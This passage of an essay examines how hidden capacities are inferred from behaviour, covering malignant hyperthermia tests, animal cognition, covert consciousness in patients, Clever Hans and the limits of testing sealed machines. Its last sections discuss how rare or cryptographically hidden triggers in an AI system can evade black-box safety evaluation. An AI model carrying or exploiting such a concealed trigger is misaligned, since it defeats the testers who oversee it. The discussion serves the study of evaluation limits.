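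### The calcium channel and the RYR1 gene

Around 1990, geneticists studying affected families traced the disposition to a region of chromosome 19 that contains the RYR1 gene. To do this, they had to know which relatives were susceptible, and because few had ever had a reaction, they relied largely on contracture tests.

The RYR1 gene encodes a channel in the wall of a muscle cell's calcium store. When a nerve signals a muscle to contract, the channel opens, calcium flows out and the muscle tightens. Pumps then return the calcium to the store and the muscle relaxes. In susceptible people, the triggering drugs make calcium leave the store faster than the pumps can return it. The muscle keeps contracting while the pumps work at full speed, and both processes use energy and give off heat. Damaged cells eventually leak potassium into the blood, which can stop the heart. The drug dantrolene acts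 as a mask by slowing the release of calcium. Largely because of dantrolene and better monitoring, only 14 of 270 confirmed reactions in Sweden were fatal, none of them after 2001.

The muscle test was still needed after the gene was known. Hellblom and colleagues report genetic results for 163 families with a confirmed reaction. Testing found a variant known to cause the disorder in 61 of them (37%), an RYR1 variant of unknown significance in another 23, and no RYR1 variant in the other 79. Some of these families had only an older test that examined parts of the gene, so modern testing would probably find more variants. Even so, *A proposed North American approach for genetic testing* (2026) puts the sensitivity of genetic testing at no more than 70%.

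A genetic test can identify a channel gene variant as faulty only if someone has already linked it to the disorder, while the contracture test can detect an abnormal response whatever its cause. This is why, as *Genetic Characteristics of Brazilian Patients with MH History* explains, a negative contracture test can rule out susceptibility but a negative genetic test cannot.

The two tests can also disagree within a family whose variant is known. In ten Swedish families, 17 people had not inherited the family's variant but still tested positive on the muscle test. Hellblom and colleagues suggest that the muscle test may have been wrong, or that these people may have had another genetic risk factor.

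The test's specificity is 94%, so chance errors could explain all 17 results if about 280 relatives without the variant had taken it. But eight of the ten families had one such result each, and the other two had nine between them. A second inherited risk factor would produce clusters like this. An inherited muscle abnormality that affects the test but does not make anaesthetics dangerous could also produce them, as could chance errors if the two families were very large. Until someone can tell which explanation is right, it is safest to treat the 17 people as susceptible.

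Japanese laboratories use a test that is closer to the mechanism. They treat muscle fibres with chemicals that remove the outer membrane, then measure how quickly calcium leaves the fibres' internal store at five different calcium concentrations. This test and the contracture test both measure what the muscle does. Both require some knowledge of where the fault lies, but not of which gene is responsible.

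### How little an uneventful anaesthetic proves

Patients who have had several operations without trouble may still be susceptible to malignant hyperthermia. Up to half of susceptible people have already had an uneventful anaesthetic with a triggering drug, according to the University of Antwerp's *Malignant hyperthermia*.

*An assessment of penetrance and clinical expression of malignant hyperthermia* (Ibarra Moreno, Hu and colleagues, 2019) estimated the risk for carriers using 125 family trees from registries in Europe and Canada. It included people who carried a known RYR1 variant and had received at least one triggering anaesthetic. Of these 229 carriers, 93 had reacted, a penetrance of 40.6%. The likelihood of a reaction on exposure was 0.25 among all carriers and 0.76 among probands, the patients whose reactions had brought their families to doctors' attention.

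The 0.25 figure must be a rate per anaesthetic, because a rate per person would be 40.6% for all carriers and 100% for the probands, who had all reacted. If a carrier has a 25% chance of reacting to each anaesthetic, regardless of what happened before, the chance of getting through three safely is 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Someone who is not susceptible will always get through them. A carrier's child starts with a 50% chance of being a carrier, and three uneventful anaesthetics lower that to about 30% (0.42 / 1.42), which is still far too high for a doctor to ignore.

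An uneventful history is even weaker evidence if carriers rarely react. *Variant of uncertain Significance (VUS) subcategorization*, a supplement on genetic variants, compares how common carriers and reactions are. About one person in 800 may carry a relevant variant, and reactions occur in between one in 30,000 and one in 100,000 anaesthetics. If carriers are as likely as anyone else to receive the drugs, only 1% to 3% of their exposures lead to a reaction. The table shows the probability that a carrier's child is also a carrier after the child has had a given number of uneventful anaesthetics, again assuming that exposures are independent.

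| Chance of a reaction per exposure | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, from affected families | 43% | 30% | 5% |
| 3%, from population figures | 49% | 48% | 42% |

Neither rate is certain. The first is probably too high, because families entered the registries only after someone had reacted. Leaving out the probands would not correct this, since it would remove every reaction the study counted. On the other hand, doctors stop giving the drugs to a family once they recognise the danger, so some relatives avoided a later exposure that would have caused a reaction.

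The second rate depends on which variants count as dangerous. *Estimating the Prevalence of Malignant Hyperthermia Susceptibility* (Efremova, Baranova and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one person in 807 carries a variant that expert panels accept as a cause. Including variants with weaker evidence raises the estimated share of carriers more than tenfold. If all of those variants were dangerous, the chance of a reaction per exposure would be less than a tenth as high. The population rate also counts only reactions that doctors recognised. For a child in a family with a known reaction, the true figure probably lies somewhere between the two rows.

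The calculation also assumes that exposures are independent. The gap between 0.25 for all carriers and 0.76 for probands could arise even if all carriers were equally prone to react. Suppose every carrier has a 25% chance of reacting to each triggering anaesthetic, and those who do not react to the first receive one more. About 44% of carriers will react, after an average of 1.4 exposures each. The rate among them will therefore be about 70% per exposure, because the group includes only carriers who reacted.

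There are better reasons to doubt independence. In the same study, men's odds of reacting were 2.4 times women's, although both had similar exposure to the drugs. The European Malignant Hyperthermia Group notes in its *Criteria for the determination of gene variants* that groups of people with different variants respond differently to the same dose. It also gives the incidence as about one in 10,000 anaesthetics in children and one in 50,000 in adults, and thinks the difference is probably due to higher penetrance in children.

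The anaesthetics also differ. The American patient association MHAUS explains in *What Accounts for the Variability of Expression of Malignant Hyperthermia?* that some patients react rapidly at first exposure, while others need many hours of anaesthesia before the first signs appear. Three short operations might therefore all end before a slow reactor showed any sign, and the third would add little to the evidence from the first. The choice of drug matters too. A Danish survey described in *Population Frequency of RYR1 and CACNA1S Variants Associated with Malignant Hyperthermia* found about one severe reaction in 62,000 anaesthetics when patients received both an inhaled trigger and succinylcholine. Milder or suspected reactions occurred in as many as one in 4,200.

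Suppose, as an extreme example, that half of all carriers never react and the other half react to 50% of exposures, so the average is still 25%. After three uneventful anaesthetics, a carrier's child has a 36% chance of being a carrier, compared with 30% if all carriers are alike, because many carriers would have come through unharmed however often they were exposed. But the chance of a reaction to the next anaesthetic is only 2%, compared with about 7% if all carriers are alike, because most carriers who have had three safe exposures never react. An uneventful history can therefore be weak evidence about whether someone has the gene but stronger evidence about whether the next similar operation will be safe.

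### The rule of three

Investigators often have no estimate like 25% to start from. They know only that they have tried something n times and that nothing happened. If the chance of a response is p in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no response at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest value of p that remains reasonably compatible with this result is the one that makes the expression equal to 5%. Any higher value would have produced at least one response more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for all but small values of n the answer is:

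upper 95% bound ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a response, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. An investigator would need 30,000 trials without a response to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. The rule is too crude for small numbers of trials, giving a bound of 100% for three trials when the exact figure is 63%. So three safe operations, on their own, are compatible with a patient having a better than even chance of reacting to the next one. Her doctor can be more confident of her safety only because most people are not susceptible.

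Yu, Betts and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Malignant Hyperthermia Features in Patients*, examined 152 volunteers from a large American health study who were found by genetic screening to carry a dangerous RYR1 variant. Hospital records showed that 68 of them had received a triggering anaesthetic at least once. None of the 68 had needed dantrolene, and none had muscle stiffness on record. The researchers also checked 120 less specific findings, such as a fast heartbeat or a stay in intensive care. They judged 112 unlikely to be malignant hyperthermia, and the records lacked enough detail to explain the other eight.

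If none of the eight was a reaction, the upper bound on the risk is 3/68, or about 4.4%, per person. It is not a risk per anaesthetic, because some of the 68 had more than one. The result is enough to show that these carriers differ from those in the family registries. If each anaesthetic had a 25% chance of causing a reaction, the chance that none of the 68 would have reacted is less than one in 100 million.

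The bound holds only for carriers and anaesthetics like those in the study, so it does not show that the family figure is wrong. Carriers found by screening may have milder variants, or may lack other genetic faults that make a reaction more likely. Anyone who had died of a reaction could not have volunteered, and people from families with a known history would probably have avoided the drugs. A doctor who applied the 4.4% to the nephew of a patient who had nearly died would be using it outside the conditions in which it holds.

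### Where challenge tests go wrong

A challenge test is useful only if the investigator knows the trigger. If a patient has had ten operations, but only with anaesthetics that do not cause malignant hyperthermia, her history puts no bound on how likely she is to react to one that does. Denborough's patient shows how easily people can define a trigger too narrowly. Some triggers may not be anaesthetics at all. Heat and hard exercise also speed up the release of calcium, and researchers suspect that they can set off reactions in some susceptible people.

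A substitute must also resemble the real trigger in relevant ways. Anaesthetists in many countries now rarely use halothane, but laboratories still test muscle with it and apply the result to newer drugs such as sevoflurane. This has worked because the newer vapours act on muscle in a similar way. It is harder to tell whether an abnormal result in a strip of muscle always means that the person would react to the anaesthetic.

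Sterling, Rosenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Malignant hyperthermia testing in probands with NO adverse anesthetic reaction*, reviewed 152 people who had taken the North American test for other reasons, mostly unexplained signs of muscle damage in the blood or long-lasting fatigue after a virus. The test was positive in 104 of them (68%), but only three carried an RYR1 variant known to cause the disorder. With a specificity of 78%, it should have given at most about 33 false positives. Sterling and colleagues lean towards the explanation that the disposition is common among people with these complaints and causes symptoms even without an anaesthetic, though they warn about the test's limits. Another explanation is that diseased muscle responds abnormally for reasons unrelated to anaesthetics, which a specificity measured in healthy volunteers would not reveal. Thirty of the 40 patients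 who took dantrolene improved, which fits the first explanation, but there was no comparison group, so some may have improved anyway. Giving the patients a triggering anaesthetic would be the most direct way to find out, but no doctor could justify it.

The test must also not change the disposition it is meant to detect. Testing the muscle outside the body protects the patient, but the muscle starts to deteriorate once it is removed, so laboratories have to finish within hours. The Empiricists' objection that cutting a body open changes its organs applies here, and technicians partly address it by checking that each strip still twitches.

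When investigators challenge a whole person, the first test can alter the result of the second. In the tuberculin test, a nurse injects a small amount of protein from tuberculosis bacteria under the skin, and a swelling suggests that the patient has been infected at some time. In people infected long ago, the immune response may have faded so much that no swelling appears. The injection can revive the response, so a second test a few weeks later is positive without a new infection. Hospitals that test their staff every year therefore often give new employees two tests at the start, to avoid mistaking a revived response for a new infection.

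## Capacities not yet displayed in animals and patients

The drugs in a contracture test act on muscle regardless of what the patient wants or understands. A capacity such as finding the way through a maze or following an instruction is harder to test for, because the animal or person must also want to do the task, understand it and be able to respond. If any of these is missing, an investigator may see no sign of the capacity even though it is there.

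### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from their use of it (performance). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with ordinary mistakes. English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed" although they know the past tense of "swim". They easily understand "The dog who bit the cat barked", but lose track when a sentence has several more clauses nested inside it. On Chomsky's account, they know the rules for such sentences but run out of working memory. An English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

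Psychologists have designed tests that get round such limits. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. In tests, they look longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That conclusion is a little strong, since babies might stare at a floating object only because it looks unfamiliar, but the test does rule out clumsy hands as an explanation.

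Firestone argues that a comparison between two kinds of mind is fair only if neither faces an obstacle the other doesn't. For example, image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo, while people see nothing in them. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people could give any answer. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than expected by chance. Identical conditions can also be unfair. Experimenters who compare how rats, children and adults learn from rewards give the rats water, the children stickers and the adults money, because money wouldn't reward a rat.

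A difference that remains under fair conditions is more likely to be real. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people. They taught him American Sign Language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speech. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but did not learn the grammar, which is some evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. But Nim was only one animal, and he had about 60 teachers in less than four years, so he did not learn to sign as a child in a signing family would.

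### Latent learning in rats

In 1929 the psychologist Hugh Blodgett reported an experiment in which hungry rats ran through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. Until the rats found food, they made only slightly fewer wrong turns from day to day. The day after they first found it, they made far fewer, and they soon did about as well as the rats that had found food from the start.

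Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze. Their comparison group of rats never found food and improved only slightly over 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook illustration of the results. A second group found food every day and improved steadily. A third group found no food until day 11. On day 12, these rats did as well as those that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*.

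The timing makes the result convincing. The rats in the third group first found food at the end of their run on day 11, so it could not affect their running until day 12. Rats that found food from the start needed many runs to reach the same standard, so a single meal could not have taught the third group the whole route. They must have learned most of it during the ten days when they seemed to be learning very little. Tolman called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) contrasts it with the view of early behaviourists, who equated learning with a change in behaviour.

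Some psychologists objected that the unfed rats did get a reward, because the experimenter took them out of the maze when they reached the end. This may be right, and it would explain their slight improvement. It matters for the theory of how rats learn, but the rats still knew more about the maze than they had shown. A more serious possibility is that ten days in the maze merely made them less nervous, so that they learned very quickly once there was food. An experimenter could test this by letting some rats spend the ten days in a different maze before feeding them in this one. If calm were the explanation, they should do as well as the other rats on the day after their first meal.

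### Rooks that used tools in the laboratory

Rooks, a kind of crow, do not appear to use tools in the wild. In *Insightful problem solving and creative tool modification by captive nontool-using rooks*, Bird and Emery (2009) tested captive birds with a vertical tube. A worm lay at the bottom on a platform that collapsed if something heavy enough fell on it. In five trials, the experimenters placed a stone where a bird could nudge it into the tube by accident. In another five, the bird had to pick up the stone and drop it in. Four rooks went on to further tests.

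Scientific American's *Rooks make hooks (and other tools) in labs, but not in wild* describes tool use that rooks have shown in captivity but not in the wild. When there was no stone in the testing cage, the birds fetched one from the outdoor run. When given a stick instead, they dropped it down the tube, and if it was too light to collapse the platform, they pushed it down. In another test, the birds had a stone that was too large for the worm's tube but could be used to get either a second large stone or a small one that would fit. All four birds chose the small one on the first try. The chance of this happening at random is one in 16, so this result alone is suggestive but not conclusive.

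The experimenters then put the food at the bottom of a tube, in a small bucket with a handle. The rooks lifted the bucket out with a hooked tool. When given only a straight piece of wire, they bent it into a hook and used that. There was already a famous example in New Caledonian crows, which do use tools in the wild. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (2017) recounts how a captive crow called Betty bent a wire to lift a basket in 2002, after her mate had flown off with the hook.

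The claim that the rooks had an unused capacity also depends on whether wild rooks use tools. *Smart rooks use tools*, a summary of the study, raises the possibility that they do and nobody has recognised it. It compares them with capuchin monkeys, which it says use tools readily in laboratories but very rarely in the wild. However, field researchers have found wild capuchins in Brazil that regularly crack nuts with stones. If some wild rooks were also found to use tools regularly, the laboratory study would still be evidence that rooks can use tools, but not that the species had left the ability unused.

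### Patients who follow commands without moving

Doctors usually judge whether a patient with a severe brain injury is conscious by giving instructions such as "squeeze my hand". A conscious patient who cannot move any muscle on purpose will fail every such test. Her injury masks her consciousness, and stronger motivation or clearer instructions will not reveal it, so she needs a way to respond that does not require voluntary movement.

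In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported the case of a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a road accident. Patients in this state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. The researchers scanned her brain with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to rest, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis activates an area involved in planning movement, and imagining walking through the house activates areas involved in finding one's way. Her brain produced the right pattern for each instruction, and the researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

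Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might activate the movement area without the patient deciding to do anything. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds and stopped when they told her to rest, whereas automatic responses to words usually fade within a few seconds. They also played a healthy volunteer sentences that mentioned tennis but gave no instructions, and these did not produce the same activity.

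Better evidence came in 2010, when Martin Monti, Owen and others asked a patient yes-or-no questions about his life. They told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and walking through his house for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear response to the sixth. Automatic brain responses to words could not explain this, because the instructions were the same for every question and the correct answer depended only on the facts of his life.

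Researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation. Yelena Bodien and colleagues studied it at several centres in 2024, using functional MRI, electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or both. Columbia University Irving Medical Center calls this the largest study of how common the condition is. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) produced the right brain activity when asked to imagine an action. The rate among unresponsive patients in general may be different, because many patients joined after their families heard about the study and contacted the researchers (Harvard Gazette, *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients*, 2024). Such families may have been more likely to have noticed signs of awareness.

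These tests show that a patient can follow a command. It is natural to infer that the patient is also conscious, since following an instruction for half a minute requires understanding it, remembering it and keeping going. Later recovery offers some support for this inference. In a 2019 study of patients with recent brain injuries, Jan Claassen and colleagues found EEG signs of command-following in 16 of 104 patients who did not respond at the bedside. A year later, 44% of these 16 patients could look after themselves for at least eight hours a day, compared with 14% of the others. This suggests that the EEG test detected a real difference between patients, but less severe brain damage could have caused both the EEG result and the recovery.

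### Whether brain activity counts as behaviour

Although a scanner looks inside the patient, the doctor interprets the result as she would at the bedside, not as evidence about the mechanism. She gives a command, waits for a response, and checks that it starts and stops at the right times. Monti's patient responded with brain activity where other people might nod. The doctor does not need to know how brain cells produce the thought of a tennis match, only that healthy people show this pattern of brain activity when they follow the instruction to imagine one and not otherwise.

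Claassen's team told patients to keep opening and closing a hand, and then to stop. A computer program learned to distinguish the two conditions from each patient's EEG recordings. If it could reliably tell from new recordings, over many repetitions, which instruction the patient had heard, the researchers concluded that the patient was following the instructions. They didn't need a theory about which part of the brain should respond, but they did need to rule out a simple reaction to the different sounds of the two instructions.

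For evidence about the mechanism, a doctor could instead measure how much sugar a patient's brain uses while she rests, and infer that she is probably conscious because the areas that consciousness seems to need are still working. The patient does nothing in this test, and the conclusion depends on a theory about what those areas do. Owen's test also used some knowledge of what brain areas do, since the researchers had to know where to look for the response. It is still best to treat it as a behavioural test. Designing it required knowledge of the brain, much as designing the contracture test required knowing that malignant hyperthermia affects muscle.

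### Why a success is more informative than a failure

A rat that runs a long maze day after day without a wrong turn must know the route, unless something else is guiding it. Repeated wrong turns could mean that the rat doesn't know the route or that it has no reason to hurry. Owen's patient knew what the doctors wanted but had no way to show it at the bedside. A patient whose injury had destroyed her understanding of speech could be fully conscious and still fail both the bedside and scanner tests.

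Patients can fail a brain test for command-following even when they have the capacity. Bodien and colleagues gave the same brain tests to 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, and only 43 of them, or 38%, produced the right activity. The other 69 may have fallen asleep, lost concentration or moved too much in the scanner. An EEG study that Damian Cruse and colleagues published in 2011 also failed to detect command-following in three of 12 healthy volunteers.

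Suppose the test detects 38% of the patients who can follow commands and wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of those who cannot. If a patient had a 50% chance of having this capacity before the test, then by Bayes' rule a positive result raises the probability to about 88%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 39%.

On the same assumptions, about 60% of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands, not 25%. But nobody knows whether the test works equally well for these patients. If their injuries mainly affect movement, they may concentrate better than many patients who can still squeeze a hand. The test would then miss fewer of them, and the true share would be lower than 60%.

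How much a positive result tells us depends just as much on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 20% instead of 5%, a positive result would raise a 50% chance only to about 66%. Cruse and colleagues reported that three of 16 patients in a vegetative state had followed commands. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 and argued that the original analysis had treated related measurements as independent, and that the patients' positive results depended on this assumption. Cruse's team defended their method.

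If a patient is deaf, a doctor learns no more from giving a hundred spoken commands than from giving one. Failure is stronger evidence that a subject lacks a capacity when the subject still fails after investigators have varied the motive, the instructions and the means of response.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's canon

In the early 1900s a retired Berlin schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans answered correctly even when strangers asked the questions and von Osten was away, and in 1904 a committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series of tests with numbers on cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time when the questioner had not.

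Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly as they asked a question, and raised their heads very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. Pfungst then took the horse's place, asking 25 people to think of a number while he tapped, and could see the movement in all but two of them. Hans only appeared to do arithmetic, but he could notice movements of about a millimetre, a capacity nobody had suspected.

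A success can therefore prove that an animal can get the right answer under certain conditions without showing how it does so. New Caledonian crows will spontaneously drop stones to collapse a platform like the one in the rooks' tube, but they may not understand that the stone's weight makes it collapse. According to *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?*, a 2016 study, they pay no attention to whether an object is heavy. The rooks that pushed a light stick down instead of dropping it seemed to take weight into account, but they could also have learned to push when dropping did not work.

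In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head between the railings until he happened to lift the latch, and then take about three weeks to do it smoothly. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches. Bluff and colleagues (2007) make the related point that birds' nests can be very elaborate, although nobody thinks that building them takes unusual intelligence.

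The main criticism of the canon is that a lower explanation is not always more probable. If chimpanzees and people behave alike when someone close to them dies, the primatologist Frans de Waal would say that similar feelings are the simpler explanation, because the two species share a recent ancestor. An investigator who always prefers the lower explanation will also miss abilities that animals have, although they will rarely credit an animal with one it lacks. Morgan accepted a higher explanation if there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher faculty.

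Critics also doubt that people would pass the tests set for animals. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation", a term from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. For example, someone who bends a coat hanger to fish keys out of a drain may be copying something he once saw, but we would still say he can make a hook.

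The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has suggested replacing the canon with a simpler principle, that nobody should accept any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals. This seems right, because it lets investigators leave a question open, which the canon discourages. Under this principle, they would rightly have withheld judgement about Hans, since nobody had evidence that favoured either arithmetic or unnoticed cues until Pfungst varied what the questioner knew.

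### Whether training reveals an ability or creates it

The rooks had ten trials with stones before the main tests, so the experimenters may have taught them part of the ability they later showed. Similarly, when engineers train an AI model to find out what it can do, the training may teach it part of what it then does. This is much less of a concern with Owen's patient, because nobody taught her to imagine tennis.

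Robert Epstein and colleagues showed in 1984 how much an animal's ability to solve a new problem can depend on its past training. They taught pigeons to push a small box towards a green spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck at a toy banana, but never to combine these skills. Then they hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere. The pigeons looked back and forth between the two, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) reports that Epstein's team said this met the criteria for insight that Wolfgang Köhler had applied to chimpanzees. But pigeons that had missed part of the training did not solve the problem.

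Critics led by Johan Lind objected that Bird and Emery had built up the rooks' behaviour by rewarding one step after another, a procedure called shaping. In a reply reproduced in *Insightful problem solving in birds* (Bownds, 2009), Bird and Emery accepted this for stone-dropping but denied it for the wire hooks, because shaping requires an animal to perform an action and be rewarded for it at least once, and the rooks had never been rewarded for bending wire. A first attempt is the best place to look for an ability that training has not created, because the animal has not yet been rewarded for the new action. According to the University of Cambridge, the hand-raised rooks made a hook on the first trial.

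Their reply answers the charge of shaping, but the rooks' older habits could still have helped. The rooks had already used a hooked tool to lift the bucket, and rooks bend twigs when they build nests. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports a test of whether such habits are necessary, using Goffin's cockatoos, which neither build nests nor specialise in using tools. Three of the cockatoos learned to bend a straight wire into a hook. A bird can therefore learn to do this without a nest-builder's habits, though the rooks may still have used theirs.

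Another control is to change the task so that the old habit is no longer enough. In a separate experiment, all four rooks dropped stones into a tube of water until a floating worm came within reach. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* (2020) quotes the researchers' warning that the birds may have begun by repeating what had earned them a worm before. But one stone had been enough in the earlier tests, and now they needed several. If the birds were simply repeating the old action and checking for the reward, one would expect them to try to reach the worm after each stone, which they did not do.

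The rats provide a third kind of control, a comparison with beginners, which investigators could use for any training. If a short course brings one group to a standard that similar beginners take months to reach, the first group probably had most of the ability already.

*Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* notes that in a version of the hook test for children, most could not bend the wire into a hook until they were about eight. Younger children who had failed could usually make one as soon as an adult showed them how. They could already bend a wire and choose a hook over a straight stick, so the adult supplied only the idea of combining the two. A five-year-old who fails the test therefore cannot yet invent the hook unaided, but can usually learn to make one from a single demonstration.

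## What behaviour provably leaves open

Better data would reduce much of the uncertainty discussed so far, which comes from small samples, patchy records and tests that suited some subjects better than others. But some questions would stay open even if an investigator recorded every response perfectly, because two hypotheses can fit the same observations but predict different future behaviour. A hypothesis is underdetermined when the available evidence fits a rival equally well. Goodman's "grue" shows that this can always happen, though it is easy to dismiss because nobody believes that emeralds are grue. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved more specific results about machines, tests and choices, and some of the rival hypotheses in their proofs are quite ordinary.

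### Machines with an unknown number of states

In 1956 Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Labs, asked what an experimenter could learn about a sealed machine by pressing its buttons and watching its light. He assumed that the machine has a finite number of internal states, that each press moves it to a state determined by its present state and the button, and that the light depends only on the state. He also assumed that no part wears out and the experimenter makes no mistakes.

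Moore proved that even under these ideal conditions, no finite experiment can identify the machine if the experimenter knows nothing else about it. Suppose she has pressed buttons 1,000 times. A second machine could behave like the first while counting the presses, then turn its light on permanently after the 1,001st. It would need many more states than the first machine, but it would have given the same responses so far. Testing several identical copies would not help her, because the counter could always be set higher than the number of presses in her longest test.

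A more familiar example is a combination lock with ten digit buttons and a reset button. It opens as soon as the last four digits entered match its code, so it needs five states, one for each number of code digits entered so far, from zero to four. If an experimenter tries all 10,000 four-digit codes on another lock and none opens it, she knows that its code does not have four digits. The code may have five digits, or the lock may be a dummy that never opens. If all 100,000 five-digit codes fail too, the code may have six digits.

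If she knew that the lock had at most five states, she could find out whether any sequence opens it by trying all 10,000 four-digit codes, resetting the lock before each one. The shortest route to any state never passes through the same state twice, so it takes at most four presses from the start. If none of these codes opens the lock, a longer sequence won't either. This argument applies to any machine with at most five states, however it is wired.

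Moore showed that an experimenter can in general identify a machine if she knows a limit on its number of states and can get it from any state to any other. Otherwise an early test may put the machine in a state it cannot leave, as when a cash machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs, and she can't see what else it would have done. A reset button or a supply of identical copies solves this problem. Even then, her tests cannot distinguish machines that are wired differently but always respond alike, so she could learn every disposition the machine has without learning its mechanism.

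Each state added to the limit multiplies the number of codes to try by ten, so a lock with at most ten states requires a billion codes, which would take about 32 years at one code per second. Knowing only that a device is finite isn't enough, because even one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states, a number with 2,467 digits. The experimenter needs a much lower limit, and she cannot get it from the tests.

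Engineers who test communication equipment often have a design to compare the device with. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently described a method, now called conformance testing, for proving that a device follows its design. Suppose the design has n states and the device has at most d more. The tester resets the device, takes it along a known route to each state in the design, tries every sequence of up to d + 1 further inputs, and then applies short sequences that distinguish the design's states from one another. If the device passes all these tests, it will respond as the design requires to every possible sequence of inputs. With k different inputs, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to:

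kᵈ⁺¹

With ten inputs, allowing for three extra states takes about 1,000 times as many tests as allowing for none. The proof does not cover a device with four extra states, in which someone could have hidden a longer code.

Many machines are easier to identify than locks. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can decipher every machine with an unknown number of states, but a large part of them can be deciphered. A lock is hard to identify because it stays shut after almost every press, whereas a few inputs are usually enough to tell apart two states of a randomly wired machine.

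An experimenter can also make progress without knowing a limit on the machine's size. If she tests longer and longer sequences after a reset, and always guesses the smallest machine that fits her results, she will eventually settle on the right one. But she will not know when she has, because she can't rule out that the next test will prove her wrong.

### Triggers that tests rarely reach

Most systems have too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers try a sample. Suppose that a share e of all inputs triggers some harmful behaviour, and that a tester draws m inputs at random. The chance that none of them triggers it is (1 − e)ᵐ, the same calculation that underlies the rule of three. If one input in 100,000 is a trigger and she runs 10,000 tests, this chance is about 90%. She would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, and about 460,000 for a 99% chance.

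Even a trigger this rare will cause the harmful behaviour about ten times a day if the system handles a million inputs a day and the trigger is as common in use as in the tests. The trigger may also be much more common in use than in the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow. A customer who drives only in a snowy region meets these rarely tested conditions on nearly every trip.

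Imagine that the trigger is present in half of the inputs in real use and always causes a failure. If the tester misses it, her results will look exactly like those from a system that never fails. The true failure rate is either 0% or 50%, so any estimate she gives must be at least 25 percentage points wrong for one of the two systems. Srivastava derives a general formula for the smallest average error that a tester can guarantee. If δ is the share of triggers in real use and L is the extra loss that a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for at least one of the two systems the average error is at least:

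(δL / 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

In this example, the formula gives a minimum error of about 11 percentage points. The real minimum is about twice that, because the tester misses the trigger 90% of the time and is then off by at least 25 points for one of the systems.

Srivastava argues that using earlier responses to choose the next input need not help a tester find a trigger. If each input independently has the same chance e of being a trigger, a harmless response gives no information about which other inputs are triggers. However the tester chooses, the chance that m tests include a trigger is at most m × e. For 10,000 tests and an e of one in 100,000, that limit is 10%, barely above the 9.5% chance from choosing inputs at random.

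In this construction, triggers are on average as rare in use as in the tests. To make them much more common in use, Srivastava supposes that someone has a secret key. The system contains a calculation that only the key holder can reverse, and the trigger is an input that this person can produce at will. A tester without the key could not find such an input with any realistic amount of computing power. The argument requires that the tester cannot run the calculation herself, and it depends on unproved cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe.

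Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint from February 2026, and parts of it are unfinished. The proof of a later result, about inspecting a system's internals, still includes a failed calculation followed by a correction. The results about missing a trigger are more reliable because they need only elementary probability. Srivastava notes that they concern the worst case and do not imply that ordinary AI models contain such triggers.

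Real triggers often resemble one another. A car that fails in heavy snow will probably do slightly worse than usual in light snow, so a tester who notices this can try heavier snow next. If she can assume that triggers cluster, choosing inputs carefully may be far more effective than choosing at random. If she can assume instead that her test inputs are a fair sample of those in real use, she can use the rule of three to bound the failure rate even if she never finds the trigger. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 0.03%.

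### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose an observer knows what a woman would do in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that he still could not work out what she wants from this knowledge alone.

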